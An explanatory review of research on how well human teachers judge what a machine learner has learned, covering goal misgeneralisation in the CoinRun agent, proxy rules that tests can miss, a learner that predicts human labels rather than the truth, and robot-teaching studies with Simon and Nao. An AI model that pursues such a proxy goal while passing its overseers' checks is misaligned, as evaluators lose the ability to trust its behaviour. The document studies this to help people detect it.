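# How accurately human teachers judge that an AI has learned what they intended

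## What it means to judge that a machine has learned, and how the judgement is scored

People often teach machines by showing examples, giving rewards, correcting errors, rating outputs or writing instructions, instead of programming them step by step. One person guides a robot's arm through a task. Another labels photographs so that a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, can label the rest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answers the raters prefer. All of these people are teachers, and the robot, the classifier and the language model are learners.

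A person teaching a machine has to judge whether it has learned what they intended. That judgement determines when the teaching stops and what work the machine gets afterwards. Researchers check how often teachers judge correctly by comparing their judgements with the machine's measured behaviour.

A teacher wants the learner to follow an intended goal, the rule or aim that should guide it in every relevant situation, but sees only the learner's behaviour. The learner may instead be following a proxy, a different rule that gives the same results in the situations seen so far. The teacher cannot tell which one the learner is following until a situation comes up in which they give different results.

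### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave what has become the standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agent was good at these levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places within reach. The agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping and dodging competently.

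The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes such cases from goal misspecification, where a developer or user gives the model an imperfect stand-in for the goal from the start. Specifying the reward carefully protects against misspecification, but it would not have helped in CoinRun.

Nor would longer observation of the training levels. Suppose a teacher is weighing two hypotheses about the agent, that it heads for the coin and that it heads right. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on evidence, gives

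odds after watching = odds before watching × P(behaviour | heads for coin) / P(behaviour | heads right)

If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin and one that simply heads right will behave the same way. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so even a thousand perfect levels don't change the odds between the two hypotheses. Watching does rule out a clumsy agent. But if the teacher becomes more confident that the agent is after the coin rather than the right-hand end, that confidence comes from something else, such as knowing what the lesson was for.

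More varied training levels help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) scattered the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, which was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. Both remedies depend on someone suspecting that the agent might be using position as a proxy for the coin.

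Guessing which proxy a learner will take up is hard. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. These agents tended to favour shape over colour. Their preferences were orderly enough that scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the others. Brown and Young also found that agents still valued features of an early training goal after further training on a different one. A teacher who takes over a previously trained learner may therefore be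 seeing the effects of training they did not observe.

### How many tests it takes

Suppose the intended goal and the proxy lead to different results in a fraction *d* of the situations that the learner will meet, and the teacher tests the learner in *n* of those situations, picked at random. One test misses the difference with probability 1 − *d*, and all *n* tests miss it with probability (1 − *d*)^*n*. The chance that at least one test exposes the proxy is therefore

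1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

With *d* = 0.05, ten tests have about a 40% chance of exposing the proxy, and it takes 59 tests to reach 95%. A teacher who starts at even odds between the two goals and then sees ten successes should still give the proxy a probability of about 37%.

The share of situations in which the *results* differ matters here, and it can be smaller than it looks. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the usual training still got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was no longer at the end. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Somebody who moved the coin once and saw the agent collect it would therefore learn very little. Over six such levels, the agent would have a better than 95% chance of missing the coin at least once, though a miss can also come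 from clumsiness.

The formula also assumes that the teacher will recognize any failure they see. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a case where this assumption fails. Even if every training label is correct, a learner may come to predict either the correct label or a proxy, the label the human would give. Both policies are optimal on the training data, and they give different answers only where the human is wrong. A teacher who marks the tests by their own beliefs will mark the proxy's answers right in those cases, so no number of tests will expose it.

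When teachers pick their own tests, the odds depend on how likely the chosen test is to fall where the two rules differ, which can be anything from zero to certainty. That likelihood will be low if the teacher has not thought of the proxy and tests the learner on cases like those in the lessons. There is some evidence of this kind of blind spot in how teachers choose lessons. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people taught a simulated learner two sorting rules. Some learners strongly favoured one rule from the start or could not represent the other. When teachers got no sign of what such a learner had picked up, they gave fewer examples of the neglected rule than when the learner showed its guesses.

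A teacher with a specific proxy in mind can do far better than chance. Langosco and colleagues wanted to know whether their agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. The two look the same in ordinary levels, so the researchers built levels in which the agent could pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going every time.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, developed some theory for tests of this kind, which they compare to a driving test. They prove that two carefully built environments can be enough to check a robot's goal across an infinite family of environments. The proof relies on three strong assumptions: the robot always acts optimally for some reward function, the tester and the robot describe the world with the same features, and the tester observes the robot's whole policy, meaning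 what it would do in every state. If the tester can only ask for individual actions, exact verification is impossible. The more modest practical lesson is that a teacher can learn more from a few well-chosen tests than from many arbitrary ones, provided the teacher knows which tests to choose.

### What the teacher is judging

"Has it learned?" can mean several things. A researcher may ask the teacher how well the learner performs, such as what share of objects a robot will put in the right bin, and then run the robot and count to check the answer. Or the researcher may show an evaluator, who need not have trained the learner, a single output and ask whether it is right. The researcher may also ask which goal the learner has, meaning which rule it would follow in situations nobody has tried.

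People can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Someone watching the coin agent on its training levels could have predicted that it would finish nearly all of them, and correctly marked each finished level as a success, while being wrong about its goal.

Most studies measure estimates of performance or verdicts on single outputs, because a researcher can count the right answers, but judgements about a goal are usually harder to score this way. Even for the coin agent, it is not obvious which single goal an observer should have to name to be right. Its actor, which chooses the moves, kept going through the wall. Its critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions right beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its output.

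Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, came closer than most to scoring a judgement about what the learner had learned. In their study, 150 people taught a virtual robot to solve a puzzle with coloured tokens. The teachers wrote down in ordinary language what they meant to teach, a language model turned each statement into a list of concepts, and the researchers compared the list with the concepts the robot had learned. One teacher meant the robot to recognise large tokens but showed it three small ones. The robot learned "small", which scores 1, a complete mismatch. Another wanted to teach different shapes and colours but used tokens with three colours and only two shapes. The robot learned only the colours, and the paper gives this a score of 0.5, although its formula divides by the number of concepts learned,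 which would make the score 0. Because the score doesn't measure what the teacher believed the robot had learned, a teacher could have a bad score while knowing that the lesson had failed.

### Scoring an estimate and scoring a verdict

The simplest score for an estimate of performance is the estimate minus the measured result, which is positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate. Huang and colleagues calculated it separately for each sorting rule, so that an overestimate on one rule could not cancel an underestimate on the other. Estimate error is the absolute value of this difference. Correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to 1 and shows whether teachers with better learners also give higher estimates.

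These scores can disagree completely. Take four learners and two invented groups of teachers, with one teacher from each group judging each learner:

| | Measured score | Estimate, group A | Estimate, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 60 | 90 | 55 |
| Learner 2 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| Learner 3 | 65 | 95 | 50 |
| Learner 4 | 55 | 85 | 60 |
| Average signed error | | +30 | 0 |
| Average estimate error | | 30 | 10 |
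| Correlation with measured score | | 1 | −1 |

Group A's estimates correlate perfectly with the truth, but every one is 30 points too high. Group B ranks the learners in exactly the reverse order, but its estimate for each one is closer to the truth than group A's. Group B's average signed error is zero only because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Group A's estimates are more useful for picking the best of the four learners, while group B's are more useful for deciding whether a single learner is good enough to use.

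Verdicts on single outputs need a different score. If a language model gives 100 answers and 90 are right, an evaluator who accepts them all is correct 90% of the time. But that evaluator's false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs accepted as right, is 100%. A low rate doesn't prove skill either, since an evaluator who rejects everything has a rate of zero. Brown, Schneider and colleagues apply "false positive" to whole learners, meaning a robot with the wrong goal that passes the test.

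Confidence, how sure people say they are, is a further measurement, and it shows nothing about accuracy until somebody compares the two.

### How well schoolteachers do

Educational researchers have compared teachers' judgements with pupils' test results for decades, and their findings give a sense of how accurate such judgements can be. The usual reference point is the 2012 meta-analysis by Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller, which combined 75 studies from 1989 to 2009. Wijnia, Loyens and colleagues report in *University Teacher Judgments in Problem-Based Learning in Higher Education* that the mean correlation between judgement and achievement was .63, with a range from −.03 to .84. In some studies, teachers ranked their pupils much as the test did, but in at least one the two rankings were essentially unrelated.

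Kaufmann's *Teachers' judgment accuracy* (2024) pooled 122 studies, including those in the earlier meta-analysis, with 85,878 pupils in total, and found a correlation of .58 between teachers' ratings and test scores. After allowance for sampling error, the correlation should fall between .42 and .74 in about 80% of studies. Tests and ratings are both somewhat unreliable, which lowers the correlation, and Kaufmann's correction for this raised it to .65.

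A correlation doesn't show whether teachers' judgements are too high. Urhahne and Wijnia (2021) reviewed 40 years of research in *A review on the accuracy of teacher judgments* and concluded that teachers tend to overestimate students' results on standardised tests.

The scores also diverge in real classrooms, much as they do in the table. *Teacher Judgement Accuracy* (Karing, Rausch and Artelt, 2024) describes a study in which 64 teachers of German predicted, question by question, how seven of their own pupils would do on a short reading test. The teachers were right about 66% of the individual answers. They overestimated the share of correct answers by 8 percentage points and judged the spread within the class about right. Yet their predictions correlated only .20 with the pupils' results, perhaps in part because seven questions do not separate pupils very well. Across teachers, the different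 scores were only weakly related (correlations between −.06 and .31), so a teacher who got the order of the class right might well misjudge its level. Karing and colleagues also summarise related work on primary schools, in which accuracy was not reliably linked to years on the job, time spent teaching the class or teachers' assessment of their own diagnostic skill.

Schoolteachers judge students' cognitive abilities less accurately than their achievement. Machts, Kaiser and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of teachers' judgments of students' cognitive abilities*, combined 33 studies of how well teachers judge intelligence, giftedness, creativity and similar traits, and found a mean correlation of .43. Wijnia and colleagues' own study asked 14 university teachers, three weeks into the first course, to predict which of 250 students would pass the year and complete the degree. The predictions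 had some value, more for students who went on to succeed than for those who failed. The teachers' reasons were mostly about how engaged and motivated a student seemed, and less often about ability, which suggests that teachers rely on apparent engagement and motivation when they cannot see what they are judging.

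## The Simon robot: estimates with and without questions from the learner

A schoolteacher can often tell from a pupil's questions what the pupil has not understood. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) looked at whether a robot's questions help its teachers in the same way in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*. Their robot used active learning, in which the learner chooses some of the examples and asks the teacher to label them. Engineers mostly use active learning because it needs fewer labels, but Cakmak and colleagues thought it might also give teachers a better idea of what the robot had learned.

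Twenty-four people taught Simon, a humanoid robot, to recognise simple figures made of coloured paper. They used 24 pieces, one for each combination of four colours, three shapes and two sizes. Placing one piece above another made one of 552 possible objects. Each person taught four concepts in four separate sessions. One concept was HOUSE, a pink triangle of any size on top of a square of any size and colour. The teacher laid out an object and either told the robot whether it was a house or tested the robot by asking. The researchers told teachers to continue until they were satisfied that the robot had learned the concept well, or thought that it had stopped making progress.

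In one session the robot asked no questions. In another it asked one after every example the teacher labelled. In the "conditional" session it asked only when the teacher's examples no longer gave it new information, or when few useful examples were left. In the fourth it asked only if the teacher said, "Simon, do you have any questions?" Each question was a spoken request to make a new example by swapping one of the two pieces for another, and teachers could ignore it. After each session, teachers estimated what percentage of future objects the robot would identify correctly.

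### Learning by elimination

For this robot, a rule is a list of properties that an object must have. There are six properties to choose from: the colour, shape and size of the top piece, and the same three for the bottom piece. Suppose the teacher starts with a large pink triangle on a large yellow square and says that it is a house. Each of the six properties may or may not matter, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit the example, from "anything is a house" to "only this exact object is a house". The robot keeps them all, and each new example removes the rules that give the wrong label for it. (Strictly, the robot keeps the rules that agree with the most examples, so that it can recover from a labelling mistake.)

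A good teacher can get from 64 rules to one with four more examples:

| Object | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Large pink triangle on large yellow square | house | 64 |
| Small pink triangle on small green square | house | 8 |
| Small orange triangle on small green square | not a house | 4 |
| Small pink circle on small green square | not a house | 2 |
| Small pink triangle on small green circle | not a house | 1 |

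The small pink triangle on the small green square differs from the first house in every irrelevant property, which eliminates every rule that mentions size or the colour of the bottom piece. Each non-house then lacks just one relevant property and halves the number of remaining rules. Cakmak and Thomaz explain in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* that five examples is the minimum for a concept of this kind.

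Hardly anyone teaches this way. Of the 24 people who taught HOUSE to the robot, 22 sensibly began with a house, but only two gave an example that cut the number of rules by a factor of eight. Only about a third of the non-houses they showed were as informative as possible. Some changed several important properties at once, so the robot could not determine which one mattered.

Showing more houses does not solve the problem. Two well-chosen houses leave eight rules that fit, and all sixteen possible houses would leave the same eight, because rules such as "anything with a pink top" and "any triangle on a square" are true of every house. Seven of the eight are proxies for the intended rule, and this experiment is unusual in that the researchers could count them.

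When tested, the robot takes a majority vote among its remaining rules. With these eight rules, a house gets all eight votes. An object with only one of the three important properties gets two, and the robot says no. An object with two of the three, such as a pink triangle on a circle, gets four of the eight, and the robot says it doesn't know. There are 108 such near misses among the 552 objects. A teacher who tests only houses and things that look nothing like houses will get only correct answers.

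The robot uses the same vote to choose its questions. It looks for an object that splits the remaining rules as evenly as possible, because either label will then remove about half of them. A pink triangle on a circle would be a good choice here. In the experiment, the robot could ask for only one piece to change at a time, so it sometimes needed two requests to get the object it had chosen, and it might already be able to classify the object produced by the first.

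### What the teachers estimated

Cakmak's doctoral thesis, *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (2012), gives the average scores and estimates. A teacher "taught exactly" if the right rule was the only one left at the end.

| Robot's questions | Taught exactly | Measured score (%) | Estimate (%) | Estimate minus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 24 | 77.8 | 88.1 | +10.3 |
| Every turn | 24 of 24 | 100.0 | 95.3 | −4.7 |
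| Conditional | 23 of 24 | 98.6 | 94.3 | −4.3 |
| On request | 20 of 24 | 97.5 | 91.4 | −6.1 |

Without questions the teachers' estimates were too high on average, and with questions they were too low but closer.

In the session without questions, 14 of the 24 teachers ended up with a robot that scored perfectly, although eight of those 14 had not ruled out every wrong rule. Nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so the average overestimate of 10 points must come entirely from the other ten teachers. Their robots scored about 47% on average, and the published averages imply that these teachers overestimated the scores by at least 24 points on average.

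That calculation takes the measured score at face value, but the score is not quite what the teachers were estimating. They gave a percentage of objects. The researchers compared it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of objects the robot calls houses that really are houses) and recall (the share of real houses that it recognises):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

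Only 16 of the 552 objects are houses, so F1 can be very different from the share of correct answers. A robot that calls anything with a pink top a house has an F1 score of 21% but is right about 78% of all objects. One that never calls anything a house has an F1 score of zero but is right about 97% of them. If the teachers were estimating the share of correct answers, their estimate of 88% might not have been too high. But about 45% of the examples they gave were houses, and if they imagined future objects in a similar mix, F1 is probably closer to what they meant. The underestimate in the session with a question every turn holds for either score, because all 24 teachers left the robot with only the right rule.

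### Did the questions improve the estimates?

Cakmak and colleagues attribute the more accurate estimates to the questions. But a teacher can't overestimate a robot that has learned everything. A teacher who ignored the robot and wrote down 92%, roughly the average of all the estimates, after every session would have been 14 points too high in the session without questions and 5 to 8 points too low in the others. The real data show much the same pattern. The real teachers did notice something, because their estimates were 3 to 7 points higher in the sessions with questions, but the scores in those sessions were about 20 points higher.

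Another problem is that everyone taught HOUSE first, without questions, and the researchers varied only the order of the other three sessions. Each way of asking questions also had its own concept: SNOWMAN with a question every turn, ALIEN with conditional questions and ICE CREAM with questions on request. The study therefore compares beginners teaching HOUSE to slightly more experienced teachers teaching other concepts.

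In a follow-up by Cakmak and Thomaz, twenty people taught HOUSE to a virtual Simon that never asked questions but was quick to test. Eighteen of them got it to a perfect score, so HOUSE is not especially hard to teach, and teachers can do quite well without the robot's questions if testing is quick. Ten of these people then taught ICE CREAM and were told to use as few examples and tests as possible. Only two taught it exactly. Practice alone therefore probably doesn't explain why nearly everybody taught the concepts exactly when the physical robot asked questions, although the instruction to be brief weakens the comparison. The follow-up reports no estimates of the robot's accuracy, so it doesn't help separate the effect of questions on the estimates from the effect of practice.

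The questions probably improved the robot's learning, since the label for a well-chosen object halves the number of possible rules whatever the teacher believes. The evidence that they improved the teachers' judgement is much weaker. A fairer test would compare teachers' estimates for robots that asked questions with those for equally accurate robots that did not.

The teachers felt that the questions helped. They rated how clearly they understood what the robot knew at about 5.1 out of 7 with questions and 4.1 without. One said that questions made it "easy to know what he knows and doesn't know". But one teacher said the session with a question every turn "turned my brain off", and another lost track of what they were trying to teach.

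### Stopping too early and going on too long

Cakmak and colleagues warn that overestimating a learner is dangerous because it leads teachers to stop too early. In the session without questions, 18 of the 24 teachers stopped while at least one wrong rule remained, and 10 of them stopped while the robot's score was still imperfect.

Cakmak thinks this was mostly because teachers found it hard to keep track of what the robot had learned. Some tested it at length, looking for gaps, but a randomly chosen test will rarely find one. If the robot has learned "pink triangle on top" and ignores the bottom piece, it will misclassify 30 of the 552 objects. Ten random tests have about a 43% chance of revealing the mistake, but a teacher who thinks to put a pink triangle on a circle will find it at once.

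Overestimation can't be the whole explanation, though. The teachers gave an average estimate of 88% just after deciding to stop, so at least some of them expected the robot to keep making mistakes. They may have thought it was no longer improving, which was a valid reason to stop under the instructions, or they may have been tired of teaching.

Attempts to make teaching more efficient can also lead people to stop early. In the follow-up with the virtual robot, the average score was 97% when people taught HOUSE without special instructions. It was 82% for the group that then taught ICE CREAM with as few examples and tests as possible. The other ten people received step-by-step instructions for the ideal five-example lesson. They taught faster at first, but only one completed the lesson in five examples. A common mistake was to change the same property again, such as by showing another wrong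 colour, when the robot needed to see a different property change. This group used about six tests per person, compared with about nine before the instructions. Cakmak argues that following the steps gave teachers a false sense of security, so they tested the robot less and missed gaps in what it had learned.

In a later experiment, Cakmak split the work between teacher and robot. The teacher gave two examples of ICE CREAM that differed in every irrelevant feature, which people find fairly easy, and then let the robot ask about the rest. People who followed this plan gave close to ideal examples. The teacher doesn't have to judge what the robot still needs to learn, because the robot works that out from the rules it hasn't yet eliminated.

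With questions, teachers tended to go on too long instead. When the robot asked a question every turn, it needed an average of 8.3 labelled examples to arrive at the right rule, compared with 10.7 for the six teachers who managed this without questions. But the teachers kept giving examples and tests, and sessions lasted about 20 steps whichever way the robot asked. An average session took 5.5 minutes with a question every turn and 6.8 minutes without questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. In this experiment, underestimating the robot wasted a few minutes, while stopping early could leave it with wrong rules. The balance would be different if each example took much more time or money.

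The robot could have announced that it had only one rule left, and Cakmak and colleagues suggest developing signals that tell teachers when learning is complete. Such an announcement would have been reliable here, as long as the labels were right, because the robot could always represent the intended rule. A learner that cannot represent the intended rule might also end up with a single rule, but it would be the wrong one.

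### Questions that teachers misread

Before the main study, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz ran a pilot with nine people in which the robot could not speak and asked its questions through gestures (*Transparent Active Learning for Robots*). It pointed at the piece it wanted to replace, looked towards a group of other pieces and lit up its ears in the colour of the one it wanted. Seven teachers saw these gestures, but five of them did not understand that they were questions. Red ears, for example, could look like a sign of anger.

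The five confused teachers did worse than the two whose robot made no such gestures. The robot averaged 71% accuracy with the confused teachers and 80% with the other two, and the confused teachers took about seven minutes longer. Almost 30% of their examples gave the robot no new information, about twice the other two's share. The researchers suspect that the confused teachers felt less need to keep track of their examples because the robot seemed to be doing it. With so few people, these numbers are only suggestive.

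For eight of the nine teachers in the pilot, estimates of how well the robot had learned a concept did not correlate with how well it had actually learned it. Some said a concept was half learned when the robot had learned it perfectly. The exception was a man who cooperated fully with the robot's requests and was correctly confident that it had learned all four concepts. But he became "skeptical" when the robot stopped asking questions, and he gave it many tests. He had stopped keeping track of its weak points himself, so without its questions he had little to judge by. Something similar may have happened in the main study, where teachers underestimated a robot that had nothing left to ask.

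Spoken questions solved the problem of the gestures, but a teacher could still underestimate the robot by taking a question as a sign of ignorance. In the conditional session, about a quarter of the robot's questions concerned objects that it could already classify, mostly because it needed them as a step towards another object. Many teachers didn't make this mistake, and they left most of these questions unanswered. Some tested the robot on the object instead and found that it answered correctly, but this made one of them doubt whether the robot was asking for the right examples.

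A robot's question can mislead a person even when the answer would help the robot learn. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) considers robots that learn people's preferences by showing them different ways of doing a task and asking which they like best. Suppose a robot that stacks dishes is learning how high to carry the plates. It may show some movements close to the table and others high above it, regardless of where the plates end up. A person watching may conclude that the robot still doesn't know where to stack them. *Here's What I've Learned* proposes that a robot should choose its questions partly for what they reveal to the person, even if it learns less from the answers. The dish-stacking robot would then put the plates in the right place every time and vary only the height.

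## The Nao robot: satisfaction against measured skill under three teaching methods

Simon's teachers all taught by labelling objects. In a thesis on robots that learn from people, Suay (2016) describes an experiment, first published in 2012, in which 31 people taught a robot one task by three methods. Six described themselves as robotics experts, 14 were novices and 11 had no background in robotics. They had ten minutes with each method, and after each session they answered the question "How well did the robot learn the task?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very well).

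The Nao, a small humanoid robot, had to clear away motorised toy bugs that crawled about on the table where it sat. It had a magnet in its right hand and a foam brush in its left. It could already pick up a bug from a marked spot, sweep a bug towards that spot, and wait for a second. It had to learn when to do each, based on where its camera saw the bug nearest to the spot. After catching a bug, it raised its arm and asked the teacher to remove the bug.

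Each method came first for about a third of the teachers, so practice should not favour any method much, though it might have in the Simon study. Teachers could end a session early, but none did, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether a high opinion of the robot leads people to stop too soon.

### Three ways to teach the same task

One method was interactive reinforcement learning, in which the teacher gives rewards and guidance on a screen. After each action the teacher could reward or punish the robot with a value between −1 and 1, and before the next action could narrow down its choices. The researchers divided the camera's picture into 100 squares. For each square the robot keeps a value for every action, initially 0.5, and it usually picks the action with the highest value. After acting, it updates the value:

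new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best value in the next square − old value)

If the next square is also new to the robot, a full reward raises the value from 0.5 to about 0.76. If the teacher gives no reward, the value falls to about 0.46, and the robot will prefer a different action in that square next time, even if the first one was right. What the robot learns in one square also doesn't apply to the neighbouring ones.

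In another session, teachers moved the robot's arms through the task by hand. An algorithm called behavior networks turned each demonstration into a chain of conditions and actions, such as "find a bug in the pick-up zone, then pick it up". Bugs kept wandering into the zones during the demonstration, and the algorithm included each sighting in the chain. One participant's robot had to find a bug in the pick-up zone four times before it would pick one up. Almost everybody taught the robot some unintended link. A typical one was to reach for a bug after every sweep, even when there was none to pick up.

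With the remaining method, confidence-based autonomy, the robot asks for help when it is unsure what to do, and the teacher chooses the right action. The teacher can also correct the robot's last choice. The robot groups the labelled positions into regions, so it can generalise from a few labels to much of the table. Three teachers gave it too few labels to make any confident predictions. Several others corrected the robot so late that it attached their corrections to the wrong position. Even so, teachers taught sweeping and picking up most accurately with this method.

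### How the ratings compared with accuracy

The researchers decided in advance which action was right for every position in the camera's picture. Sweeping was right in 12.5% of positions, picking up in 10.4% and waiting in the other 77.1%. A robot's accuracy was the share of positions for which it had learned the right action by the end of the ten minutes.

The table shows how strongly the teachers' ratings correlated with this score. The 95% intervals and shares of variation are calculated from the published correlations, assuming that each correlation includes all 31 people.

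| Teaching method | Correlation | 95% interval | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and guidance | .16 | −.21 to .49 | 3% |
| Moving the arms | −.35 | −.63 to .005 | 12% |
| Labels when unsure | .39 | .04 to .65 | 15% |

With 31 people, a correlation has to be at least about .36 in either direction to pass the usual 5% test, meaning that a correlation that far from zero would occur less than 5% of the time if ratings and accuracy were unrelated. Only .39 passes. Suay doesn't state how many people each correlation includes. If the correlation for labels leaves out the three teachers whose robots couldn't make predictions, .39 still passes, but with 25 people it would not. With three tests, at least one correlation would pass about 14% of the time even if ratings and accuracy were unrelated under every method.

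The last column is the square of the correlation, which gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, as Bland and Altman (2011), in *Correlation in restricted ranges of data*, explain. Even with labels, then, measured accuracy accounts for only about 15% of the variation in ratings. (Suay skips the squaring in a related result, and takes a correlation of .64 between the number of labels and accuracy to mean that labels account for 64% of the improvement. The figure should be 41%.)

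These correlations are well below the correlation of about .6 between schoolteachers' ratings and pupils' test scores, but they are ordinary for people rating their own work with a machine. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) used the raw data from 73 studies of people using software and devices. In the six studies that both asked people how well they had done and measured it, the average correlation was .22, with a range from −.23 to .80. *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) analysed 90 usability tests and found that satisfaction correlated about .51 with completing a task when people gave the rating straight after that task, but only .24 when they gave one rating at the end of the whole test. The Nao teachers gave one rating for ten minutes of mixed successes and failures, though they gave it immediately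 afterwards.

Unlike the estimates in the Simon study, these 1-to-4 ratings also can't show whether teachers thought too highly of the robot, because no point on the scale corresponds to a particular percentage.

### Why rewards gave such a low correlation

Suay concludes that teachers judged the robot most accurately when they taught it with labels. The evidence doesn't support this for labels against rewards. If the true correlations were equal, a gap as large as the one between .39 and .16 would arise by chance about a third of the time. (This calculation treats the two groups of ratings as coming from different people, so it is approximate.)

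The robots taught with rewards were also hard to tell apart. None had learned the right action for more than about 22% of positions. A robot choosing at random among three actions would be right a third of the time, so the score apparently gives no credit for positions where the robot had no preference and chose at random. A robot that had learned the right action for 22% of positions and chose at random in the rest would act correctly in about 48% of all positions, compared with 33% for one that had learned nothing. A teacher would have had ten minutes to notice that difference, while the robot was also trying things out.

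When scores lie close together, correlations tend to fall even if people judge just as well. In a medical example from Bland and Altman, waist size and body mass index (weight relative to height) had a correlation of .82 in one group of people, but the correlation was lower within each of four narrower bands of body mass index. Waist size still rose with body mass index at the same rate, but body mass index varied less within each band, so it explained a smaller share of the differences in waist size.

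The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose that ratings rise steadily with accuracy, with the same amount of random scatter whichever method people use. If the correlation is *r* for one set of robots, and the scores of another set are only *u* times as spread out, the correlation for the second set will be

*r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

Suay's plots run to 25% accuracy for rewards and 80% for labels, which suggests that the reward scores were about a third as spread out as the label scores. Putting *r* = .39 and *u* = 1/3 into the formula gives .14, close to the .16 the researchers found. Teachers may therefore have judged the robot equally well under both methods.

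### A robot that only waits

The negative correlation for moving the arms may not mean that teachers preferred the worse robots, because a robot could score well on this measure and still fail at the task. A robot that never moved would score 77.1% but never catch a bug. One that swept and picked up in exactly the right places, but also moved whenever it should have waited, would score 22.9% and could still clear the table. A teacher who wanted the bugs gone would prefer the second robot, even though it would waste about nine seconds on each unnecessary pick-up and about five on each unnecessary sweep.

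Suay suggests that teachers judged the robot by how many bugs it picked up and gave it little credit for waiting at the right times. Robots taught by moving their arms had only three accuracy scores: 0% if they had learned none of the actions, 10.4% if they had learned to pick up, and 77.1% if they had learned to wait. None had learned to sweep. If every teacher whose robot picked up bugs had rated it 3, and every teacher whose robot only waited had rated it 2, ratings would have had a correlation of −1 with accuracy and +1 with whether the robot could pick up bugs, leaving aside the robots that had learned nothing.

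The scores also seem inconsistent with one participant's network, which Suay calls correct. It made the robot pick up a bug whenever one was in the pick-up zone. If the robot waited the rest of the time, it should have scored 87.5%, but no robot taught by this method scored that. The teacher may have changed the network later, or the researchers may have credited each robot with only one action. If they did, a robot that caught bugs would have scored 67 points less than one that did nothing.

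The score also gives equal weight to every position in the picture, although the robot didn't encounter them equally often. It responded to the bug nearest the marked spot, and there were usually several on the table. If three bugs wander evenly over the visible area, at least one will be in the pick-up zone about 28% of the time, but picking up makes up only 10.4% of the score. Counting the bugs that each trained robot removed in a fixed time would have been closer to what teachers were trying to achieve.

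The teachers may still have been wrong. A robot that reached for a bug after every sweep would have caught some bugs by luck, so its teacher may have rated it too highly. Without a count of bugs removed, we can't separate the teachers' errors from the mismatch between their goal and the researchers' score. The correlations for rewards and labels used the same score, so they may be misleading too.

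People's idea of success can differ from a success score even when they assigned the score themselves. In *RoboArena* (2025), a project for comparing robot control programs on real robots, evaluators watched two programs attempt the same task, gave each a score for partial success and said which they preferred. In 11% of comparisons, the preference did not match the scores. In one case, both programs completed the task, but the evaluator preferred the one that did it on the first try.

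Satisfaction can also depend on how easy the teaching was. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm by guiding it by hand, using a joystick or making hand gestures. The robot then replayed each demonstration. People were most satisfied with the quality of their teaching when they guided the arm by hand, which they all found easiest. Yet averaged over the three tasks, the replays succeeded about equally often after hand guidance (76%) and joystick control (78%). People were better at comparing tasks, since the robot failed more often on the ones they rated harder. A developer who chose a teaching method based on teachers' satisfaction might therefore pick the easiest one, even if another method produced a better robot.

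### What teachers needed to know

Many Nao teachers who used rewards saw no improvement until the end of the session. Some stopped giving rewards, or changed how they gave them, to get a better response. This could make the robot's performance worse, because under the update rule a correct action slowly loses value when nobody rewards it. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) point out in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* that a robot may learn continuously while its teacher notices only once the change in behaviour is large enough to see.

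Teachers can also make the opposite mistake. Dallas and colleagues reviewed 20 papers on teaching robots, including some in which the robot did not learn from the teacher at all. In three of these, scripted movements, gaze and quick responses were enough to make the robot seem to adapt. Teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing to help it, but this had no effect on what it did later.

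All 31 Nao teachers wrote comments at the end. They most often asked for more feedback about what the robot was sensing, a better idea of what it understood about the task, and a more natural way to communicate with it, particularly speech. With the arm-moving method, for instance, nothing showed teachers which condition the robot had just added to its chain.

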